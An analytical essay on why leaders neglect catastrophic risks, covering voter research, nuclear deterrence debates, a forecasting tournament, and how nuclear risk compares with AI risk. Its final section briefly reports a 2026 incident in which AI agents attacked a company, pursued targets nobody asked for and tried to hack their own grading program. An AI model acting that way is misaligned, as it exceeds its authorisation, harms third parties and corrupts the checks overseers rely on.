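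A politician's incentives differ from the country's. Over a four-year term, the measure in the example has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a war, so a president who adopts it will almost certainly pay for it and leave office without any visible benefit from it. Unless voters reward prevention for its own sake, a measure that is excellent value for the country may still be a poor choice for the person who has to approve it.

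### Do voters reward prevention?

Hurricanes and floods happen often enough for researchers to test this by comparing elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending over the three years before each election, both on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They looked at changes within each county and adjusted for national swings, so that counties that always vote Republican or often flood would not distort the result.

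Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

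This was a poor use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less, since governments tend to fund the most urgent work first. But even if the estimate were several times too high, preparedness would still pay for itself.

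Several of the results count against the explanation that voters care only about the near future. Voters did not respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years, and they ignored preparedness projects even when the same administration had begun and finished them. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared benefits such as clearing debris did not. If this carries over to nuclear policy, it is discouraging for arms control, because dismantling a warhead gives voters no direct payment, while building missiles pays wages in particular districts.

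Fifteen years later, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argued in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that political scientists had misjudged voters. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when the pandemic was less prominent, gave similar results.

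The respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. To check whether people vote as they say they will, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that American state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of referendums from state legislatures in general.

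Both studies could be right, because voters may want prevention without noticing who provides it. The survey told respondents what each governor had done, but few real voters know which flood barriers their president has paid for. Politicians also seem to misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that state legislators thought the public cared more about relief than preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise spending on prevention, so voters don't hear about it and the belief goes uncorrected.

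A little evidence suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, the American government gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democratic vote shifted 1.9 percentage points further in the party's favour in those counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warned that the counties may have differed in other ways. Public attention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their main concern, although the two polls asked slightly different questions.

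None of this research concerned nuclear war, and the comparison is imperfect. A president who wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war cannot point to a recent one, the way a governor asking for a levee can point to last year's flood. Voters may also see an arms treaty as a concession to an enemy, which is not a concern with flood control.

### Why rare disasters are different

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who has worked on environmental policy in the White House, thinks that the rarity of some catastrophes creates a separate problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises his argument. In an ordinary "tragedy of the commons", such as overfishing, each user gains by taking more than the shared resource can bear, but people can learn from the damage and agree on rules. They can't learn this way from a catastrophe that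 happens only once or has never happened, so Wiener argues that they should take precautions before they have any experience of it.

Wiener names three causes of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic". People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and there are no examples of an unprecedented disaster. The second is mass numbing, which is much the same as the psychic numbing that Slovic studied. The third is "underdeterrence", in the legal sense. Fear of punishment makes a factory owner careful, but less so when the disaster might also destroy the courts.

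Nuclear war only partly fits this account. People can easily picture a nuclear explosion because of Hiroshima and decades of films. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about very rare risks, but in the 2024 survey the median member of the public gave a probability twice as high as the median expert's. His point about learning fits better. Governments have learned from false alarms and accidents, but there has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states for them to learn from.

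Precautions can also create new dangers, as Wiener warns. Defenders of deterrence think that disarmament is a precaution of that kind.

### The case for deterrence

On this view, leaders who kept nuclear weapons were preventing a catastrophe. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before 1945 and none since, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. The strategist Edward Luttwak credited this to "the very terror of nuclear weapons". In 1983 the political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil", because both sides had planned for war and feared it would turn nuclear.

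Defenders add that a disarmed world could be more dangerous than an armed one. The economist Thomas Schelling (2009) complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that hardly any supporters of abolition had asked what would happen if a major war broke out afterwards. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them. Rebuilding them would be faster because the knowledge would still exist. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator, so inspectors might never find it.

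Schelling then imagined what governments would do as war approached, and wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." Each government would have to assume that its rivals were racing to rebuild their nuclear weapons, so it would race too. The first to finish might bomb the others' laboratories or demand their surrender before they caught up. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep plans, trained staff and lists of targets ready at all times.

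The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has replied that Schelling underestimates how much would have to change before countries disarmed. They would give up their last weapons only if they no longer believed such weapons could win them much, and they would have set up a strong system for enforcing the ban with conventional forces. A rival's attempt to rearm would then be less frightening. This reply is reasonable for a crisis soon after disarmament, but governments and beliefs change, and Schelling's scenario requires only one major power to lose faith in the system decades later.

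Schelling's argument against a world without nuclear weapons does not justify having 70,000 of them, and he accepted that drastic cuts in American and Russian arsenals made sense. He was more wary of some safety measures, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. This would give people more time to think before a launch, but an enemy could then disable the force by hitting the missiles, the stored warheads or the roads between them. Moving the warheads back during a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack. Leaders who declined such a measure might have had a good reason, but it is much harder to find one for failing to open a shared warning centre.

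Whether deterrence is worth its risks depends on how likely a world war would be without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a world without nuclear weapons would face a 1% chance each year of a war killing 50 million people, or 500,000 expected deaths a year. If nuclear weapons eliminated this danger but made possible a war killing one billion, they would save lives on balance only if the yearly chance of that war were below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the yearly chance of a world war without them were 0.1% instead, the limit would be 1 in 20,000. Someone who thinks the great powers had already become unwilling to fight another world war should therefore accept much less nuclear risk.

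### John Mueller's doubts about both sides

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the Second World War had been terrible enough to discourage another, with or without the bomb. In his view, the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries able to start a third world war, were the main winners of the second and had little reason to risk what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both governments also knew that a small war could grow into a long and ruinous one.

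Mueller gives American industry as an example of what the Soviet leadership had to fear. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots while also fighting Germany and Japan. Even if Stalin's army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising again and wearing it down.

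One objection is that the First World War was also terrible and did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that Germany and Japan wanted territory in the 1930s, whereas the leading powers after 1945 were content. His answer fits the Cold War better than the present, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to change Ukraine's borders by force and China claims Taiwan. A defender of deterrence would add that Russia attacked a country outside NATO's nuclear protection and has avoided open war with those inside it, though NATO's conventional strength might explain some of that caution.

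Mueller also thinks that people have greatly exaggerated the danger. In a 2018 essay published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he lists failed predictions. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that several nuclear weapons would explode within ten years. In 1979 the eminent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau thought a strategic nuclear war was unavoidable. Mueller puts the cost of the American arsenal during the Cold War at $5 trillion to $10 trillion. He adds that the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which American leaders justified partly as a way to stop a dictator from getting the bomb, killed more people than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

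If Mueller is right, leaders worried too much about nuclear weapons and often did harm by acting on their fears. That would undermine the inaction argument, which holds only if they neglected a grave danger. But he also wants governments to shrink their arsenals and give up dangerous strategies, keeping just enough weapons to deter a future Hitler. A government that followed his advice would do much of what arms controllers have asked for.

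### What a long peace can prove

Mueller and the defenders of deterrence disagree about why the peace has lasted, but both treat it as a sign of safety. Mueller writes that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks, but those are not the only possibilities. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be about 45%.

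The record modestly favours low estimates. Eighty years without nuclear war are about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.05% as at 1%, so someone who at first thought the two equally probable should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. This is evidence against Snow's certainty, but much weaker evidence against an expert who puts the risk at a quarter of a percent.

Survivorship bias further weakens the record of nuclear peace as evidence of safety. Investors who look only at funds still in business will overestimate how safe funds are, because the failed funds are missing from the list. Similarly, if every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would see an unbroken peace, however dangerous the past had been. Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the peace is still some evidence about the risk, but it is weakest as evidence about the very worst wars.

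Fred Iklé, who ran the American arms control agency under Presidents Nixon and Ford and later held a senior post in Reagan's Pentagon, thought that luck explained much of deterrence's record. Michael Krepon's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes a 1973 essay in which Iklé recalled that Winston Churchill, while praising deterrence in 1955, had admitted that it did not cover "lunatics or dictators in the mood of Hitler" in his last days. Iklé complained that strategists had ignored this gap. He was sceptical of arms control, but he wanted to drop plans for immediate retaliation because they leave no time to discover a mistake. One could therefore reject disarmament and still think that deterrence needed major changes.

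Deterrence also has to keep working. Hellman calculated how small yearly risks add up over a lifetime, and they keep adding up for as long as the policy lasts. At the median expert's estimate of 0.24% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5% over the next twenty years and 38% over the next two hundred. A leader could reasonably accept a 5% risk to avoid something worse while looking for a safer arrangement. Accepting a 38% risk is much harder to defend, and a government with no plan to replace deterrence is in effect doing so.

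### Was there a better option between 1945 and 1949?

American leaders did make one attempt to prevent the arms race, though Branwen charges that they let it begin without any meaningful attempt to stop it. In March 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, released a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any country with its own plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether the plant was peaceful.

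President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it tougher by insisting that violators be punished and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty under which countries would destroy all their nuclear weapons within three months and settle most questions of enforcement later.

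Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans might have destroyed their bombs while Soviet scientists secretly built some. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs and would always know how to make more. In December the United Nations commission on atomic energy backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent.

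The plan's failure is better evidence of how hard it was to reach an agreement than of indifference in Washington. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and his government was extremely secretive. He would probably have refused any version that let foreign inspectors go where they liked. A more generous offer might still have done better. Acheson thought Baruch's demand about the veto would make the plan fail, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

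The scientist in Branwen's parable proposes something harsher, an ultimatum to accept inspection or face destruction. John von Neumann, on whom Branwen based the scientist, seems to have wanted to attack without an ultimatum. According to a 1957 obituary in Life magazine, he urged the United States after the war to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had its own. The obituary also quoted him as saying in 1950 that if others asked why not bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. By then the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb. William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) also says von Neumann supported a surprise attack. The obituary is second-hand evidence that von Neumann had no chance to correct.

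The philosopher Bertrand Russell came closer to proposing an ultimatum. In articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948, he suggested that while only the United States had the bomb, the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if necessary. But he wanted the threat to lead to a form of world government, and stopping one rival's research was only part of that aim.

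Truman had good reasons to reject either course. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and American planners expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Even after winning the war, Washington would have had to inspect laboratories and factories across a huge, hostile country for decades, and then decide whether to threaten Britain and France when they wanted bombs too.

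The ultimatum might still have turned out better than the arms race if Stalin had given in or if the arms race had ended in nuclear war, but nobody in 1946 could have known whether either would happen. The ultimatum would probably have led to war soon, with a fair chance of not even preventing the possible later war it was meant to avert. A leader who refused it for that reason was right, and the refusal does not count as failing to act on the danger.

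A more plausible missed chance came in October 1949, soon after the Soviet test. The American government asked its scientific advisers whether to hurry to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. All eight advisers at the meeting opposed a crash programme. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so the pledge would not need inspectors on Soviet soil. They also thought the existing American stockpile was enough to answer a violation. Stalin might have refused or cheated, but Truman would have sacrificed far less by making the offer than by going to war or surrendering his atomic bombs. In January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb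 to continue without making the offer.

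## Do people who dismiss nuclear risk also dismiss risks from AI and nanotechnology?

Most of the leaders discussed so far recognised the danger of nuclear war. The carry-over claim is that people who dismiss this danger will also dismiss the risks from AI and molecular nanotechnology. Testing it requires asking the same people about several risks, and until 2022 hardly anyone had done this carefully with a large group.

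### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, other specific risks or existential risk in general. From June to October, both groups estimated the chances of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

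The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explained the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first answered alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of people like themselves, and later in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. Finally, each team read what other teams had concluded. Participants could revise their answers at every stage, and together they wrote about five million words of explanation.

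The organisers paid prizes for the comments that teammates found most useful and set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts. For the long-range questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, because a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the nuclear results, Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, and Karger's interview. The expert figures for nuclear weapons come from nuclear specialists, and those for AI come from a separate group of AI specialists.

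| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes participants' risk estimates as "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. If this pattern holds in general, someone who thinks nuclear war very unlikely will probably be relaxed about AI too.

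The announcement doesn't give the size of the correlation, which would depend a good deal on the method used to calculate it. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the forecasts into yearly risks. The lowest nonzero forecast for AI works out at about 1 in 100 billion for the whole period to 2100, while the median AI expert said 3%. With answers so far apart, a few very high estimates can dominate a correlation between the raw percentages. A correlation between rankings, which uses only the order of the estimates, could be quite different.

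### Four months of argument

Hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger put little weight on this because the experts were still about eight times as worried, and news during those months might have changed their estimates anyway. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

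Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a form of motivated reasoning in which participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody would be able to embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The explanation could also apply to the sceptics, who would be defending a low number instead of a high one.

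Perhaps the participants had too many topics to discuss. For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people to argue about AI alone, partly to find out what would change their minds. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% or more, and the other put it at about 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that even one of the most informative short-term questions they could find was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

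But when the same people considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the worried group put the risk from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics mostly expected the danger to arrive later, so whether they dismiss AI risk depends on the period in question.

### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the predictions. Both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance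 and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The two groups had not underestimated technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions.

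The more accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term risks, so others cannot simply follow them. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any risk by 2100. The superforecasters' failure to foresee AI's progress is a good reason to distrust their timing. But it does not by itself show that their 0.38% estimate was too low, because many of them already expected powerful AI this century and doubted that it would kill everyone.

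### Why the estimates might move together

Karger thinks the correlation may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. Someone who believes governments usually muddle through crises has reason to give low estimates for nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI alike, while someone who thinks institutions are fragile has reason to give high ones. This is the best version of the claim that dismissing one risk carries over to others, because the shared belief is about people and institutions and so would also apply to dangers nobody has thought of yet.

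The risks may also affect each other. AI could make it easier to design a disease or could destabilise nuclear deterrence, so a person who expects very powerful AI should raise their estimates of the risks from engineered disease and nuclear war. In the follow-up project, the worried group said that a long war between major powers would change their view of AI risk considerably, apparently because it would speed up investment in AI. People with these beliefs would give correlated answers even if they had no general tendency to worry.

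Another possibility is that people use small numbers differently. One person writes "1%" for anything that seems very unlikely, while another writes "one in a million". If both answer questions about nuclear war, AI and asteroids, the first will look more worried about all three, although they may have the same opinion of each.

The tournament's survey of the public shows how large this effect could be. Several hundred people first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then asked for answers as odds and provided a list of eight or ten events of known probability for comparison. Although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI, their median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and their median for any cause fell to 1 in 15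 million.

The second survey both changed the format and added examples, so its results can't show how much each change affected the answers. The lower answers may not be more accurate than the higher ones. When the researchers later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained, apparently to say that the risk was tiny rather than to give a specific estimate. A member of the Institute's staff expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible to such effects, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but as of 2022 nobody had tested this.

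Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimates for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which suggests that the experts don't simply give higher numbers for every risk. Individuals within each group may still have differed in their tendency to give high or low estimates. A better test would ask each person about several dangers with known rates, such as lightning and bee stings, and use the answers to correct for this tendency. If nuclear and AI estimates were still correlated after this correction, the evidence for the carry-over claim would be much stronger.

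### Who took part

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and often conclude that they should work on existential risk. The movement's books and discussions cover nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, so a newcomer may start to worry about all of them around the same time.

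This can produce a correlation that has little to do with how individuals think. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 belong to such a movement and 50 don't. Among members, 80% worry about nuclear war and 80% worry about AI. Among non-members, 20% worry about each. Within each half, people who worry about nuclear war are no more likely than the rest to worry about AI. But across all 100 people, 68% of those who worry about nuclear war also worry about AI, compared with 32% of those who don't. The pattern might disappear among heads of government, few of whom attend these meetups.

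Selection may also have hidden some of the correlation. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. People who dismiss all of these risks matter most for the claim, and they had the least reason to spend four months discussing them. The organisers recruited many of the experts through their own professional networks, and Karger described the result as a convenience sample. None of the published results describe politicians or billionaires as a group.

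### Worriers and the unworried

Psychologists were looking for a general tendency to see risk long before the tournament. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Lennart Sjöberg argued that some people rate almost every hazard high and others rate almost every hazard low. Together, this "risk sensitivity", people's attitudes to the particular technology and their specific fears explained roughly 30 to 40% of the differences in their ratings. That is a lot by the standards of the field, but risk sensitivity accounts for only part of it.

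A general tendency to dismiss risk might be more common among elites than among the public. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) surveyed 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards, from cigarettes to nuclear waste. White men rated the risks lower than everyone else did, and about 30% of them accounted for most of the difference. These men had more education and higher incomes than the other respondents, and trusted experts and authorities more. In these respects, they seem closer to company directors and senior officials than the average respondent does. But the hazards were mostly threats to health, and someone who thinks pesticides are safe may still fear nuclear war.

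Ordinary people don't treat nuclear weapons and AI as the same sort of danger. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, about 42% of American respondents chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4% chose AI. Many people who take nuclear war seriously therefore rank AI well below it. Worry about the two risks could still be correlated, since the people who worry most about nuclear war could also be the ones who worry most about AI.

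### People who fear one and not the other

Scott Alexander is a clear exception to the claim that people who dismiss nuclear risk also dismiss risks from AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he considers nuclear war very unlikely to reduce humanity below 5,000 people, because some would survive in bunkers and on remote islands. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it only to between 20 and 25% after seeing the tournament's results. Toby Ord similarly estimates the risk from AI to be a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war. Both doubt that a nuclear war would end humanity, though neither thinks it would be minor. In their view, AI could hunt down or outlast survivors, which bombs cannot do.

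In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), by contrast, the psychologist Steven Pinker ridicules the idea of an AI that escapes human control but treats nuclear war as a real danger and supports practical steps to reduce it, such as taking missiles off high alert. The tournament's superforecasters were less dismissive of AI risk than Pinker, but their median probability for a nuclear catastrophe was about twice that for one caused by AI.

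The gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament also varied by risk. The nuclear experts' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters' median, while the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. For extinction, the gap was similar for both risks, at seven or eight times, partly because forecasters disagreed about whether smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would ruin harvests worldwide. Someone could accept most of what nuclear specialists say about the chance of a terrible war but very little of what AI specialists say about AI.

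People often have reasons for doubting AI risk that don't apply to nuclear risk. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament whom Alexander quotes, found that many of the others saw recent AI progress as more hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are known to work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may have been unconcerned because they didn't know the research, or they may not have read it because they saw no need to. Both explanations concern their knowledge of AI safety specifically.

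People can take a risk seriously even if they think it is unlikely. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When the superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They seem to have thought that AI was less dangerous than nuclear weapons this century but more neglected.

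### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by placing molecules precisely. Since an assembler could build another assembler, a few could soon become trillions. Drexler warned that assemblers able to copy themselves using ordinary plants and air might spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". He also thought governments might use assemblers to make weapons quickly and cheaply, and later considered this the greater worry.

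Many chemists did not believe assemblers could work. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He argued in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that cells already contain machinery that assembles proteins step by step. Smalley answered that this machinery needs water and can make only certain kinds of material, which would rule out most of what Drexler promised.

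Official reviews tended to side with the sceptics, at least about the near future. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no evidence that anyone would build such self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and focused on whether tiny particles in existing products might be toxic. That year Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix that factories could make molecular products without containing anything able to copy itself in the wild. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such factories could do.

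Researchers on existential risk remained worried for longer. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophes about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5% for weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI and 1% for nuclear war. Fourteen years later, nanotechnology was no longer one of the tournament's main risks. It came up mostly in discussions of AI, where some forecasters mentioned "nanobots" as one way an AI might kill people.

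Smalley's case shows why a person's view of this technology is a poor guide to their other views. He thought assemblers were impossible, yet he spent his last years warning audiences about energy shortages and other global problems, including war and terrorism. A physicist could fully accept his objection, which concerned chemistry, and still worry about missiles on high alert, because the United States proved in 1945 that nuclear weapons work and nobody has built an assembler. If anything, people who judge a danger by the evidence that it is physically possible should usually dismiss the risk from nanotechnology before they dismiss the risk of nuclear war.

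People who know nothing about the chemistry of nanotechnology may rely more on their general outlook to judge its risks. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology in the ordinary sense, which includes materials already on sale. Most of their American respondents had heard little or nothing about it. After reading a balanced account of its risks and benefits, people who tended to be suspicious of industry became more worried, and people who tended to favour industry became less worried. A minister who hears about an unfamiliar technology in a ten-minute briefing might well respond the same way. The claim that attitudes carry over from one risk to another is most plausible in such cases, but the attitude carried over is towards industry, and it need not match someone's attitude to nuclear weapons.

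### What one person's dismissal is worth

Suppose a campaigner is about to meet a legislator who has called nuclear war a fantasy, and wants to guess whether the legislator also dismisses AI risk. In this invented example, 400 of 1,000 legislators dismiss AI risk, and 60% of those also dismiss nuclear risk. Of the 600 who take AI risk seriously, 30% dismiss nuclear risk.

| | Dismiss AI risk | Take AI risk seriously | Total |
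|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss nuclear risk | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| Take nuclear risk seriously | 160 | 420 | 580 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Before knowing anything about the legislator, the campaigner should have put the chance that the legislator dismisses AI risk at 40%. Learning that the legislator dismisses nuclear risk raises that chance to 240 out of 420, or about 57%. The correlation in this table is 0.3. If it were twice as strong, with 80% and 20% in place of 60% and 30%, the chance would be about 73%, and a campaigner who assumed that people who dismiss nuclear risk also dismiss AI risk would still be wrong about more than a quarter of them.

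The campaigner would learn more by asking people why they dismiss nuclear risk. Suppose some of the 420 say that experts are always predicting disasters that never come, and that 60% of those who also dismiss AI risk give this reason, but only 20% of those who don't. Of the 180 people who give it, 144, or 80%, dismiss AI risk. Suppose others say that a nuclear war would leave plenty of survivors, and that 10% of those who dismiss AI risk give this reason, compared with 40% of those who take it seriously. Of the 96 people who give it, only 24 dismiss AI risk, which is 25%, well below the 40% the campaigner started with.

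## Is nuclear risk an easier test than AI, and how have leaders responded to AI so far?

Branwen's forecast about AI depends on whether nuclear weapons were the easier test, not on whether individuals hold the same attitude to both dangers. Nuclear weapons were the easier test if a leader who wanted to act had clearer evidence, fewer people to persuade or less to give up than with AI.

### Seven ways to compare the cases

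*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works propose very different policies but largely agree on how the two cases differ. People still dispute the risks of AI, whereas nobody doubted what a bomb could do after Hiroshima. States built the bomb, but private companies are building AI. AI also has uses in almost every industry, and inspectors can find a missile more easily than a copy of a program.

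| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | Two ruined cities in 1945 | Cyberattacks and other incidents, no catastrophe | Nuclear |
| Expert agreement | Agreement on the harm, not the likelihood | Disagreement on both | Nuclear |
| Visibility | Mines, enrichment plants, missiles, test explosions | Software, though training it takes big data centres | Nuclear |
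| Number of actors | One country until 1949, nine now | Several companies, plus anyone who downloads a released model | Nuclear, with an exception |
| Commercial value | Little, apart from power stations | Enormous | Nuclear |
| Military value | The basis of some countries' security | Growing, but no country yet stakes its survival on it | AI, for now |
| Danger to the builder | Only if a war or accident follows | Possible even if nobody means harm | AI |

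The best evidence of harm from AI so far is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. People can see the danger of nuclear weapons in a photograph of Hiroshima, but to find this incident frightening they have to imagine the same behaviour in a much more capable system.

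Before 2026 there was even less evidence of AI's effects. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. He concedes that good policies were also hard to design for effects that had not yet appeared.

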